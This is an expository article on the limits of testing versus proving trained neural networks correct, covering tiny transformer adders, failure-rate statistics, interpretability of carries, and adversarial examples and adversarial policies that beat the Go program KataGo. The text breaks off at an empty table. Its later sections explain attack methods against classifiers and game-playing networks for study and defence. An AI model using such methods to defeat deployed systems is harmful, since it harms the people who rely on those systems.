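# Trained neural networks: passing tests and being proved correct

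## What training produces, and what it would mean for the result to be correct

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights or parameters, that determine its output for each input. People seldom choose the weights by hand. Instead, they collect examples of the behaviour they want and run a procedure called training, which adjusts the weights until the network's outputs on the examples are close to the desired ones. Networks trained this way label images, recognise speech and write software.

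Training produces a list of numbers, without a description of what the network computes or a proof that it is right on inputs nobody has tried. People have to investigate its correctness afterwards by testing it, searching for failures, attempting a proof or examining how it works internally. These methods differ greatly in what they can establish, and even passing a very large test suite can leave open whether the network is correct.

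### How a network gets its weights

A network is usually written as f(x; θ), where x is the input and θ (theta) stands for all the weights. Each unit in the network multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the total. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the outputs of the previous one as its inputs.

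A single ReLU unit can compute the larger of two numbers, a and b, using the formula a + ReLU(b − a). If b is greater than a, the unit outputs b − a and the total is b. Otherwise, the unit outputs zero and the total is a. These two cases cover every pair of numbers, so checking them proves the formula correct. Larger networks are built from the same kind of unit, but n units allow up to 2ⁿ combinations of "on" and "off", which is too many to check by hand when n is in the thousands.

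The transformer, the design behind today's large language models, works on a sequence of tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or single digits. It represents each token as a list of numbers. Attention layers move information between positions, and small layered networks (multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs) then process each position separately. The transformer outputs a score for every possible next token. The surrounding program uses these scores to pick a token, appends it to the sequence and runs the network again.

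Training also needs a measure of error, the loss L(θ), which averages over the examples how far the outputs are from the desired ones. Gradient descent starts from random weights and repeats one step many times:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

The gradient ∇L lists, for every weight, how steeply the loss would rise if that weight grew a little. Each step moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction, and the learning rate η sets how far. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, point out that nothing in this process is hidden, because researchers can write down the update rule and record every weight at every step. In their view, the process is hard to understand because it is complex. The rule also responds only to the loss, so it can make a change that lowers the loss whether or not the resulting weights amount to a method anyone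 would recognise.

A network could score well by memorising its training examples, so developers keep some examples, called held-out data, out of training and measure the error on those. Statistical theory supports this practice. *Beyond Statistical Learning* (György, Lattimore and colleagues, 2025) explains that if n examples are drawn independently from one distribution, and the network is chosen without looking at them, its average loss on those examples is typically within about 1/√n of its average loss over the whole distribution. This guarantee covers only the average loss, and only for the distribution that supplied the examples.

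### Two ways to get an adding machine

A programmer who wants a machine that adds whole numbers can write down the rule from school. Start at the units with a carry of zero. At each place, add the two digits and the carry, write the last digit of the result, and carry the 1 if there is one. At place i, counting the units as place 0, this means

aᵢ + bᵢ + cᵢ = rᵢ + 10·cᵢ₊₁

where a and b are the digits of the two numbers, c is the carry and r is the digit written. Multiply the equation by 10ⁱ and add it up over all places. Every carry cancels except the last, which becomes the leading digit of the answer, and what remains is the statement that the written number equals the sum. The argument takes a few lines and covers numbers of any length. The programmer may still mistype the rule, but there is an argument to check the program against.

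The other way is to train the network. In AdderBoard, a public contest that Dimitris Papailiopoulos maintains, entrants compete to build the smallest transformer that adds two numbers of up to ten digits. The contest ranks trained networks separately from hand-coded ones, whose designers worked out the weights analytically. In April 2026 the smallest hand-coded entry had 10 parameters and the smallest trained entry had 62. An AI research agent described in *Infinity Machine* (2026) has since designed an adder with 5 parameters, in an eight-minute run that cost $1.05. All three networks scored 100% on the contest's check of 10,000 random pairs and 10 edge cases.

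Networks in both categories perform the same tasks. According to Papailiopoulos, attention lines up the matching digits, the MLP does the arithmetic for each digit, and the carry passes along as the network produces its answer one digit at a time. Someone who has set 10 weights by hand can explain the purpose of each one and use that to argue that the network adds correctly, although the contest does not require such an argument. Someone who has trained the 62-parameter network can describe the recipe (which weights share a value, which optimiser ran) and report the score, but the recipe only explains how they found the 62 numbers, not why those numbers add correctly.

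There are 10²⁰ possible pairs of inputs, and the random part of the check samples 10,000 of them. In 45 billion of the possible pairs, such as 9,999,999,999 + 1, a carry starts at the units and runs through all nine other places. That is only about one pair in 2.2 billion, so 10,000 random pairs will almost certainly include none. The edge cases include the longest carries only because somebody who already knew how addition works put them there.

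In 2015 Kaiser and Sutskever presented the Neural GPU, a network that could do arithmetic on random binary numbers a hundred times longer than those it was trained on. A year later Price and colleagues found that it failed on sums with long carries and on some highly regular inputs. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) cites this episode as a reason to distinguish success on finitely many tests from exactness.

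### Correct about what, and on which inputs

A *specification* is an exact statement of which outputs are acceptable for which inputs. For an adder it is short: given a and b, the only acceptable output is a + b. For most things people want from a network, writing one is much harder. A *counterexample* is an input on which the network breaks its specification, and a *random test* checks the network on inputs drawn at random from a stated distribution. *Formal verification* is a mathematical proof that the network meets its specification on every input in a stated set. The claim to prove has the form

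for all x in X, the property P holds of f(x)

where X is the set of inputs and P expresses the specification (P may refer to x as well, as it must for addition). Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, note that in practice verification programs attack the claim from the other side and look for some x in X where P fails. If the program finds one, the claim is false. If it can show that none exists, the claim is proved. A test settles the matter for one x at a time.

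Nobody can write down what makes an image a picture of a cat, so for image classifiers researchers usually prove a weaker property called *local robustness*. X is then the set of images that differ from one particular photograph by at most a small amount ε, and P requires the classifier to give all of them that photograph's correct label. Such a proof covers infinitely many inputs if pixel values can vary continuously, but it doesn't cover photographs outside X.

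The choice of X can determine whether even a tiny network is correct. Suppose that training on the larger-of-two-numbers task ended near, but not at, the ideal weights, giving 1.0001·a + 0.9999·ReLU(b − a), with the result rounded to the nearest whole number. For whole numbers from 0 to 4,999, the error before rounding never exceeds 0.4999, so the rounded answer is always right. The same two cases as before prove this. The network would therefore pass every test on numbers below a thousand, but if X extends to 10,000, the claim that it is correct is false, because it outputs 10,001 when both inputs are 10,000.

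People who ask whether a network "works" may be asking how often it errs on some distribution, whether it ever errs on some set, or why it behaves as it does. György and colleagues make the first two questions precise. Statistical learning aims at a low expected loss, which is the average loss over a distribution μ. Exact learning, a term they take from Dana Angluin's work of the 1980s, aims at a low worst-case loss, which is the largest loss over all inputs x. An adder that failed on every full-length carry but on nothing else would have an error rate below one in two billion on random pairs, yet it would have 45 billion counterexamples.

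A network's error rate can also change completely when the distribution of inputs changes. György and colleagues cite experiments in which Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on simple reasoning problems. The networks could be perfect on new examples from the training distribution but drop to chance level on another distribution, even though nobody had designed it to make them fail. György and colleagues conclude that developers of reasoning systems should aim for correctness on all inputs. They grant that this goal is out of reach where data alone defines the right answer, as in speech recognition. Their case for the goal seems strong for arithmetic and deduction, where the rules are clear, but it does not provide a way to check whether a network has met it.

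The question of why a network behaves as it does can be answered separately from the other two. Someone could run the slightly-off maximum network on all 25 million pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 4,999 and establish that it makes no errors on them, without knowing how it works. Conversely, a researcher might correctly show that an adder's attention layer pairs up the right digits, while a small inaccuracy in some weight still makes a few sums wrong. An explanation must be exact and complete to support a claim about every input.

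### How far theory explains training

If researchers had a good theory of why gradient descent finds networks that work, they might hope to infer a network's correctness from how it was trained. For a long time they had little such theory, and in December 2017 this led to a public quarrel. Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht had won the "test of time" award at NIPS, as one of the main machine-learning conferences was then called. In the acceptance speech, Rahimi said that machine learning had become "alchemy". According to the blog post *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), he meant that the field relied more and more on tricks that work well but that people understand very poorly.

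In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, Yann LeCun called the comparison with alchemy insulting and wrong. He wrote that the telescope came before the theory of optics, and the steam engine before thermodynamics. He also thought the attitude was dangerous, because a preference for methods with guarantees had led researchers to abandon neural networks for more than ten years despite good evidence that they worked. Rahimi answered in *Response to Yann LeCun* that he was asking for simple experiments and simple theorems, and that mathematics for its own sake would not help. He and Recht added in *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017) that they had not meant "alchemy" as an insult, and that by rigour they mostly meant controlled experiments. One of their worries was that just changing the order in which a computer adds numbers can send gradient descent to a very different solution.

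The history LeCun cites is a fair defence of using methods before anyone can explain them, but it is a weaker answer to the complaint that "because it worked" had become the normal justification. Neither man was discussing how to prove a particular network correct.

Theory has moved on since. Simon and colleagues argue that a "mechanics" of learning is taking shape, and some of their evidence is quite specific:

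- For networks without nonlinear units, theorists can solve the course of training exactly under simplifying assumptions. Such networks pick up the strongest patterns in the data first.
- In large networks the loss on test data falls along a predictable curve, a power law, as computing power, data and network size grow.
- The sharpest curvature of the loss tends to rise during training and then hover near 2/η, when each step uses all the data. Theorists can explain why it stops there, though not yet why it rises in realistic networks.
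- Engineers can tune the learning rate on a small network and carry it over to a large one, following a scaling rule that came out of theory.

There are also large gaps. No theory reliably predicts the exponents of those power laws. Many researchers believe that training favours simple functions among those that fit the data, but they have defined "simple" precisely only in special cases. Simon and colleagues concede that the training and use of large models "remains more alchemy than science", but they expect major progress on the open theoretical questions within a decade. They answer the objection that decades of effort have produced no theory by arguing that the systems worth explaining are recent and that sciences usually take this long.

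By their own description, they seek coarse, aggregate statistics of learning and prefer accurate average-case predictions to worst-case bounds. Even if their programme succeeds completely, the resulting theory could forecast a network's error rate to many decimal places without establishing whether the network is correct on every input. The theory would also describe what a training recipe tends to produce, whereas a verification claim is about one particular set of weights. *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization* (Back de Luca and Fountoulakis, 2026) reports on 150 transformers trained with one recipe to recognise correct sums of 12-bit numbers. All 150 passed every training and validation check, but 44 still made errors on held-out data, and the inputs they got wrong mostly differed from network to network. A perfect theory of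 the recipe might predict that 44 would fail, but someone would still have to examine the networks to find out which ones.

A stronger theorem would establish that every network produced by a certain recipe is correct. The work of Papazov and colleagues comes closer to this than most. They trained small networks to control a device that reads, writes and moves on a grid of symbols, using recordings of the schoolbook procedures for arithmetic. For binary addition, 25 recordings with numbers of at most three digits were enough for the trained network to pass tests at 5,000 digits, the longest they tried. They then extracted finite tables of rules from trained networks and proved that the tables carry out addition exactly, at any length. But the proof starts from the finished tables, after training is over, and would be the same if someone had written the tables by hand. For the neural networks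 themselves, the proofs need further assumptions about numerical stability, which they support with experiments.

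## Random tests: what a run of passes shows

Suppose a tester draws N inputs at random from some distribution and the network gets every one right. Let p be the network's failure rate, the share of inputs from that distribution on which it violates its specification. The weights don't change between tests, so only the choice of inputs is random. If the draws are independent, the probability that the network passes all N tests is (1 − p)ᴺ.

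A large p would make a clean run very unlikely. By convention, testers rule out any p for which the clean run would have had less than a 5% chance, which leaves

p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

The 3 is −ln 0.05, about 2.996, rounded up, and statisticians call the shortcut the rule of three. "95% confidence" means that someone who always uses this method will wrongly rule out the true failure rate at most one time in twenty. It is not the probability that this particular network's failure rate is below the limit, which also depends on what one had reason to believe about the network beforehand.

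If a ten-digit adder passes 10,000 random tests, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 0.03%. There are 10²⁰ possible pairs, so the adder could still get about 3 × 10¹⁶ of them wrong. Ten times as many tests lower the limit only tenfold. Lowering it to a single failing pair would take 3 × 10²⁰ random tests, three times as many as testing every pair once.

### Carries that ten thousand tests miss

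The bound is a worst case, and one might doubt that a real network would have a fault so rare. Addition has a natural candidate. A carry starts at a place where the two digits sum to 10 or more, as 45 of the 100 possible digit pairs do. It then travels on through the higher places for as long as the digits there sum to exactly 9, as 10 of the 100 pairs do. A carry that starts at a given place and crosses the next five therefore has probability 0.45 × 10⁻⁵. In a ten-digit sum it can start at any of the five lowest places. No two of these cases can occur together, because the later carry would have to start at a place where the digits sum to 9. The total is

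5 × 0.45 × 10⁻⁵ = 2.25 × 10⁻⁵

Now imagine a network that handles a carry across four nines but always fails when there are five or more. Its chance of passing 10,000 random tests is (1 − 2.25 × 10⁻⁵)^10,000, or about 80%. The same calculation works for other lengths:

| The network fails when a carry crosses | Share of random pairs | Failing pairs out of 10²⁰ | Chance of passing 10,000 random tests |
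|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more nines | 0.31% | 3.1 × 10¹⁷ | practically none |
| 4 or more nines | 0.027% | 2.7 × 10¹⁶ | 7% |
| 5 or more nines | 0.00225% | 2.25 × 10¹⁵ | 80% |
| 6 or more nines | 0.00018% | 1.8 × 10¹⁴ | 98% |
| all 9 places above the units | 0.000000045% | 4.5 × 10¹⁰ | over 99.999% |

So random tests are very good at catching a network that first fails at three nines and nearly useless against one that first fails at six. If a tester initially thinks the network is equally likely to be exact or to fail from five nines on, 10,000 passes should raise the tester's probability that it is exact to only about 56%. The tester would need about 133,000 random pairs for a 95% chance of catching the five-nine fault at least once, and about 6.7 billion for the same chance of catching a network that fails only on the full-length carry.

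In *Spec2Weights*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) measured how often random tests miss faults in small networks. A language model had written the networks' weights from a plain-language specification, without any training. They changed single weights and used exact methods to establish which of the altered networks were wrong. Random tests of 20,000 inputs missed 42 of the 567 faulty networks, or 7.4%. The experiment shows that changing a single weight can cause errors too rare for a fairly large random test to find. However, these faults were artificial, and the rate for trained networks could be quite different.

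Random tests could catch some of the networks' original flaws but missed others. One network was supposed to give the day of the week, but the language model had written a constant as 4 instead of 5, so every answer was a day off and any test would have caught it. Another computes shortest road distances. It passed every test on maps of up to 200 junctions, but it is wrong for every distance above 4,096 because an internal quantity goes out of range.

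### What the bound assumes

The draws have to be independent. Ten thousand sums taken from one company's ledger may all share the same few digit patterns, and would then provide much less evidence than 10,000 independent tests.

The inputs in use also have to come from the same distribution as the tests. Suppose an accountant uses the adder to check that two parts of a budget make up a round million, such as 437,218 + 562,782. The units digits sum to 10, and the digits in each of the five places above them sum to 9, so a carry crosses five nines. This happens in every such check unless the two parts end in zeros. The imaginary network that fails on 0.00225% of uniformly random pairs would therefore fail on about 90% of these checks. Its clean test would still be sound evidence about uniformly random pairs, but the accountant rarely adds pairs like those.

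Finally, the 3/N rule requires that nobody used the test set to choose the network. Suppose a developer trains 1,000 networks, each of which fails on 0.05% of pairs, and runs them all on the same 10,000 tests. Each network has about an e⁻⁵, or 0.7%, chance of passing every test, so about seven will pass. If the developer submits one of those seven and applies the rule, the stated limit will be 0.03%, which is below the network's true failure rate of 0.05%.

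The repair is to allow for the number of candidates, k. A network with failure rate p passes with probability at most e^(−pN), so the probability that any of k such networks passes is at most k·e^(−pN). Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

p ≤ ln(k/0.05)/N

With 10,000 tests, the limit rises from 0.03% for a single network to 0.076% for the best of 100 and 0.1% for the best of 1,000. It grows only with the logarithm of the number of networks, so choosing among a few hundred raises it by a factor of two or three, provided every network tried is counted.

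The formula no longer holds if the developer uses the scores to design the next candidate. Each score can take 10,001 values, so ten rounds of scoring and adjustment could lead to any of roughly 10,001⁹ networks. Replacing k with that number raises the worst-case limit to almost 0.9%. A developer who can see which pairs failed can fix those pairs, and then only the network's limited capacity gives any guarantee. For example, a network with 62 weights of 32 bits each has at most 2¹⁹⁸⁴ possible settings. Treating all of them as candidates gives a limit of about 14%, however the developer arrived at the winner, provided the architecture was settled beforehand.

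These are worst cases, and a developer who isn't trying to fit the test will usually do much better. Drawing new random inputs after the weights are final is an easy way to avoid the problem, and the 3/N rule then applies in full.

### What AdderBoard's test establishes

AdderBoard lists scores of 100%, but Papailiopoulos requires only that an entry reach at least 99% accuracy on the 10,000 random pairs. A public script generates these pairs from a fixed starting number, or seed (2025), and adds the ten edge cases. Anyone can therefore generate the random pairs, so although the rules call them held out, it is up to entrants to keep them out of training.

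Eleven of the 19 trained networks on the April 2026 list scored below 100%. One with 95 parameters qualified with 99.03%, a score that implies roughly 10¹⁸ wrong answers over all possible pairs. A network that got every carry across three or more nines wrong would also qualify easily, with about 31 errors in 10,000. Paradigm's *About the Addition Competition* describes a parallel contest, run by an investment firm, with a pass mark of 9,900 out of 10,010. The ten edge cases count the same as other questions, so a network can fail all ten and still qualify.

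At least one designer deliberately aimed for the 99% bar. In *181-parameter transformer-like models for 10-digit addition* (February 2026), Liu planned a network that uses only each place and the two below it, and so loses any carry that comes from further away. Liu expected 99.5% accuracy and conceded that this was "somewhat hacking the 99% target". That figure seems to be for single digits, but the contest marks whole sums. A carry crosses two or more nines in about 3.6% of ten-digit sums, so this plan would score about 96.4% and miss the bar. A network that used one more place would qualify, but it still couldn't add, because it would lose carries from further away.

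Entrants have kept shrinking their networks. *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev, 2026) describes a trained adder with 57 parameters, five fewer than the smallest trained entry on the April list. According to its file, the hand-coded *TinyAdder* has 9 parameters but pushes the rules on what counts as one. The 5-parameter hand-coded design in *Infinity Machine*, from October 2026, passed the official check on three seeds. It also passed on 10,000 pairs from a seed hidden from the agent that designed it, a fresh test that avoids the reuse problem. No entry, trained or hand-coded, appears to come with a proof that it is right on all 10²⁰ pairs.

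Papailiopoulos calls a hand-coded entry a constructive proof that the architecture can represent addition. But a constructive proof needs both an object and an argument that the object does what it should, and entrants have to submit only the object. The argument is harder to supply than it looks, because the designs usually rely on quantities that are close to, but not exactly, what the designer wants.

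The 5-parameter adder, for example, writes the answer starting from the units, and at each place it must compute whether the place below produced a carry. Let s be the sum of the two digits being added in the place below and o the digit the network has already written there. Then s − o is 9 or 10 if there was a carry and 0 or −1 otherwise. One part of the attention layer computes a third of this difference, and a smooth switch turns the result into a carry of 1 or 0. On paper, the proof is an argument by cases, as short as the one for the larger of two numbers.

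In the actual network, attention gives at least a little weight to every position in the sequence, so the computed difference depends slightly on all the other digits. The switch also gets very close to 0 and 1 without reaching them. A full proof would have to add up these small errors, including the computer's rounding, and show that they never change a digit. This looks manageable for a network with five parameters, but running the test script is much easier.

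The 36-parameter hand-coded adder is more sensitive to numerical precision. *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition* explains that attention accumulates the entire sum in a single number by giving each digit a tenth of the weight of the one before it. The ratio is only approximately a tenth, so the designer added a large negative constant to bring it closer. The number also needs at least 11 decimal digits of precision. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic has about 7, so the network works only in double precision. Someone could understand and accept the whole explanation but still get wrong sums by running the network in the usual 32-bit format.

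Networks with hand-set weights can still be proved correct. Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved 12 of the 15 networks they wrote exact on stated sets of inputs, one of them after correcting the day-of-the-week constant. Their proof for a network that checks 16-digit card numbers covers all 10¹⁶ of them. They didn't have to run the network on each number, because the digits can lead to only 145 different internal states. None of the networks is a transformer.

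### Training on the hard cases

Random data with too few long carries to test a network on them also has too few for the network to learn from. Zarechnev therefore put many more into the training examples, starting with a high proportion and phasing them out as training went on. With this recipe, a 74-parameter network learned to add from all three random starting points that Zarechnev tried. An earlier recipe with fewer long carries had worked from only about one starting point in ten on a 75-parameter network.

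Three successes out of three is a small sample, so the new recipe's failure rate could still be as high as 63% at 95% confidence. This figure comes from the exact formula for passes and failures, 1 − 0.05^(1/3), because the approximation 3/N is useless when N is 3. Even so, a recipe that worked one time in ten would have only a one-in-a-thousand chance of succeeding three times in a row, so the improvement is very probably real.

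The cause is less clear, because Zarechnev changed the phasing-out schedule at the same time. The old schedule removed the long carries whenever accuracy was high. Accuracy then dropped, the carries came back, and the cycle repeated. The new schedule reduced them steadily regardless of accuracy. The extra carries may have helped mainly because the new schedule no longer removed them whenever accuracy was high.

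During training, the share of sums these networks get entirely right can swing between 50% and 100% for tens of thousands of steps before settling. A developer who saved the weights every thousand steps and submitted the version that did best on the public test would be choosing among dozens of candidates, which would affect the bound as described above.

Other researchers have tried to find out how the networks add. In *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2024) studied a one-layer transformer and found that it handled each digit in a separate stream. They also found a rare type of question on which its loss was high. In *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) attribute this to cascading carries. For example, when asked for 555 + 446, the network answered 901 instead of 1,001.

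A one-layer network trained on five-digit sums made 12,621 errors in a million questions, or about 1.26%. In uniformly random pairs of five-digit numbers, a carry passes through two or more consecutive columns whose digits sum to nine 1.35% of the time (3 × 0.45 × 10⁻²). The two rates are close, so the network seems to have handled carries through one such column but failed on carries through two or more.

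Quirke and colleagues then enriched 60% of their training data with difficult cases. For addition, they changed one of the two digits in randomly chosen places so that the pair summed to 9. Adding hard examples had sped up the one-layer network's training but had not lowered its final loss. Good results also required a second layer.

Of the 15 two-layer networks trained only for addition, on numbers of 5 to 15 digits, nine made no errors in a million questions and four made between one and three. The other two were the 15-digit network, which made 10 errors, and the 14-digit network, which made 199. Of all 46 networks, including those trained for subtraction or for both operations, 29 made fewer than ten errors per million, which the paper describes as 99.999% accuracy.

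For a network that makes no errors on a million questions, they give an upper limit of 3.69 per million on the failure rate. This is higher than the 3.0 given by the rule of three because they use a two-sided interval, with only 2.5% in the upper tail. At ten digits, a limit of 3.69 per million still allows about 3.7 × 10¹⁴ failing pairs. If the million questions were uniformly random, only about 22 of them had a carry across five or more nines, and the odds were about 2,200 to 1 against even one having a full-length carry.

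The five-digit networks, by contrast, could be tested on every input. There are only 10¹⁰ pairs of five-digit numbers, so trying them all would take 10,000 times as long as the test that Quirke and colleagues ran. That would settle the question for those networks without any statistics.

### What the causal tests of the algorithm add

Quirke and colleagues also wrote down an algorithm that they believe the accurate networks follow. It classifies each place as certain to produce a carry (the digits sum to 10 or more), certain not to (8 or less), or uncertain (exactly 9). It then resolves an uncertain place by looking at the next one down, and continues until it reaches a place that is certain. The units are always certain, because nothing carries into them. It is easy to see that this is correct for numbers of any length. (They also ran a million additions through a Python version without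 an error, which is much weaker evidence than the argument.)

Whether the networks really follow the algorithm is an empirical question. For every accurate network that could add, an automated search looked for components whose position and behaviour matched the algorithm's steps. Each component was then disabled to see whether the expected digits went wrong. The search found the required parts in all 27 networks.

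In more detailed experiments on four of the networks, they took the internal activity that represents a carry in one sum and copied it into the processing of another. When the copied activity differed only in the relevant carry, only the digit affected by that carry changed, and when the carry was the same in both sums, the digit stayed the same. This is good evidence that these networks compute a multi-digit carry and use it roughly as the algorithm prescribes, which a score on a million questions could not have shown.

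It is not evidence that they always do so. In one five-digit network, Quirke and colleagues kept the 48 of 152 components that their map identified as useful and replaced the output of each remaining component with its average. The reduced network kept 94% of the original accuracy, or 62% under a harsher form of replacement. A random set of 48 components kept none, so the map clearly identifies the right parts. But the original network makes fewer than four errors per million questions, while the reduced one makes several per hundred. The two networks compute different functions, and whatever accounts for the difference lies outside the map.

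They acknowledge other gaps. In networks with many digits, they could not trace where the running carry comes from, and they did not establish that any single component selects the digit that determines the carry. Their method also tends to overlook redundant components, since disabling one of them changes nothing. For the networks outside the group of four, the evidence comes from the automated search and from disabling components.

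A proof would have to show that the network carries out each step of the algorithm correctly for every input, and limit how much all the remaining components could change the result. The causal tests also sample inputs, so they would miss a failure on one pair in a billion as easily as the original test does.

### Very low failure rates

Engineers faced the same arithmetic long before anyone tested transformers on addition. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered programs such as aircraft controls, which were customarily required to have a failure probability between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ on flights of one to ten hours. They pointed out that software does not wear out. A program is correct or incorrect from the start, and its failures look random only because its inputs arrive at random. The same is true of a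 trained network with fixed weights.

If failures occur at a rate λ per hour, the chance of T hours without one is e^(−λT), so showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below λ takes 3/λ failure-free hours. For 10⁻⁹ per hour, that is 3 × 10⁹ hours, or about 340,000 years. Butler and Finelli use a stricter example, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for an entire ten-hour flight. A single copy of such a system would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait for a failure to 114 years.

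They also considered whether a record of finding and fixing bugs could replace the missing test time. In an earlier experiment on six programs, the failure rate had fallen steeply with each repair, and they extended that trend to estimate when the rate would reach the required level. The last bug that needed fixing would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear, depending on the program, assuming the trend continues far beyond the data.

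Several versions can also be run together and vote on the answer. The very low combined failure rate depends on the versions failing independently, and Butler and Finelli argue that nobody can establish that by experiment at such low rates. Voting may seem attractive for neural networks because they are easy to retrain and, in Back de Luca and Fountoulakis's experiment, the failing networks mostly erred on different inputs. But networks trained on the same data with too few long carries could easily share a weakness.

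These test times depend on how often the system acts. A flight controller makes at least ten decisions a second, so a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour flight allows at most 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per decision. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system which acts only once a day, and which a tester can check in a tenth of a second, would need only 1.32 years of testing. It may well be possible to test a small, fast network on billions of questions if the answers can be marked automatically, as a line of ordinary code can do for an adder. If a person has to judge each answer, even 10,000 tests are expensive. When failure rates are too low to measure by sampling, some researchers try to deduce an estimate from the weights instead.

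Testers can also focus on the cases they expect to be hard, which can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose the ten-digit adder passes 10,000 random tests, all from pairs in which a carry crosses five or more nines. Its failure rate within that group is then below 0.03%. Since the group makes up 2.25 × 10⁻⁵ of all pairs, such failures affect fewer than 7 in a billion pairs overall. Getting the same assurance about long carries by sampling from all pairs would take over 400 million tests.

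The assurance covers only that group. A network might also fail whenever the first number ends in 73918, which nobody would predict from understanding addition. This would affect one pair in 100,000, or 10¹⁵ pairs in all. Ten thousand ordinary random tests would miss the fault 90% of the time, and 10,000 long-carry tests would do no better. Outside the chosen group, the limit on the failure rate is still about 3/N, where N is the number of ordinary tests.

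Quirke and colleagues found a fault of this less predictable sort in subtraction. When the two numbers were identical, an early network answered −000000 instead of +000000. For six-digit numbers, this affects one question in a million, so a million random questions would have had a 37% chance of including none of these cases. Once they knew about the fault, they could add more such cases to the training data, and anyone can now add them to a test. People could predict that long carries would be hard because they already understand written addition. People have no comparable understanding of how to label photographs or write software, so nobody can list the hard cases in advance, and testers have to search for inputs that make the network fail.

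## Deliberate searches for failure

Training and random tests both give more weight to common inputs, so rare faults tend to remain after both. But an opponent can look for a rare fault and trigger it repeatedly, for example by sending a million copies of one message that gets past a spam filter. New circumstances can also make a rare input common, as they did for the accountant whose sums always came to a round million.

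Testers can play the opponent themselves. Instead of drawing inputs from a distribution, they run a program that looks for a counterexample.

### Adversarial examples

Szegedy and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that image classifiers with good test scores misclassify images that look just like ones they classify correctly. Researchers call these images adversarial examples. The paper suggested that adversarial examples are so improbable that a test set almost never contains one, yet so densely spread that one lies close to virtually every test image.

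The usual way to find them turns gradient descent around. An attack keeps the weights fixed, computes how the loss changes with each number in the input, and moves the input to raise the loss. The fast method that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Every number in the image changes by the same small amount ε, up or down, whichever increases the loss. Stronger attacks take many smaller steps and stay within ε of the original.

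Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that such small changes work because networks behave almost linearly. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, which can be scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose a unit multiplies each number by a weight of size w, positive or negative, and adds up the results. If every number moves up or down at random by 8/255 (about 0.03), most of the changes cancel, and the total typically moves by about 1.7w. If each change instead has the same sign as its weight, nothing cancels and the total moves by 96w. The chosen change has 55 times the effect of random noise of the same size, so a network can withstand a lot of random noise and still be easy to attack.

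The main defence is adversarial training, in which developers generate such examples during training and teach the network to label them correctly. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 98 networks hardened against changes of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The most robust of them labels 93.6% of unaltered test images correctly, but only 75.28% when a standard set of four attacks may alter them. The best ordinary network labels 99.5% of unaltered images correctly, so robustness comes with some loss of accuracy on those images.

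The 75.28% is an upper limit, because a better attack could lower it, but some of the failures may not be real mistakes. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) describes a network that scored 73.71% under attack, and people also misclassified many of the altered images that it got wrong. A change of 8/255 can alter what some of these tiny pictures show, contrary to the specification's assumption, so even a perfect classifier could not score 100%.

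### The Go experiments

Go is a board game in which players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's groups. KataGo, a publicly available program, learned the game by playing against itself. Its network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and a search then examines possible continuations. When KataGo searches 4,096 positions per move, it is much stronger than the best human players.

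In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo. This attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned from its own moves. It could query KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the weights, so it could not compute the network's gradients.

Wang and colleagues' first attacker led KataGo, playing without search, to pass too early and lose under the scoring rules. It won 99.9% of its games after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. They then blocked premature passes, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched program.

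So they trained a new attacker against the patched version. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, which the attacker then captures. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The attacker won all 1,000 games against unpatched KataGo when KataGo played without search, and 97.3% when it searched 4,096 positions per move. At 10 million positions per move, where each move takes over an hour on good consumer hardware, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

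The attacker is bad at Go. *Human games*, a page on the project's website, reports that Tony Wang, a novice, beat it convincingly. Enthusiasts and professionals had been using KataGo since 2019, and as far as the researchers knew, nobody had exploited either weakness. Years of ordinary play had tested KataGo extensively, but not on the positions that expose these weaknesses.

People can carry out the ring attack too. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned it from the game records and, without a computer's help, won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would practically never lose.

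In December 2022, KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of KataGo's training games, at first 0.08%, from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The original attacker then won none of 50 games against a version using a little search, but the attacker recovered with more training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later versions that had been trained this way and tried two more defences. In one, they alternated nine times between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, whose attention layers connect distant points directly.

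| Program attacked | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
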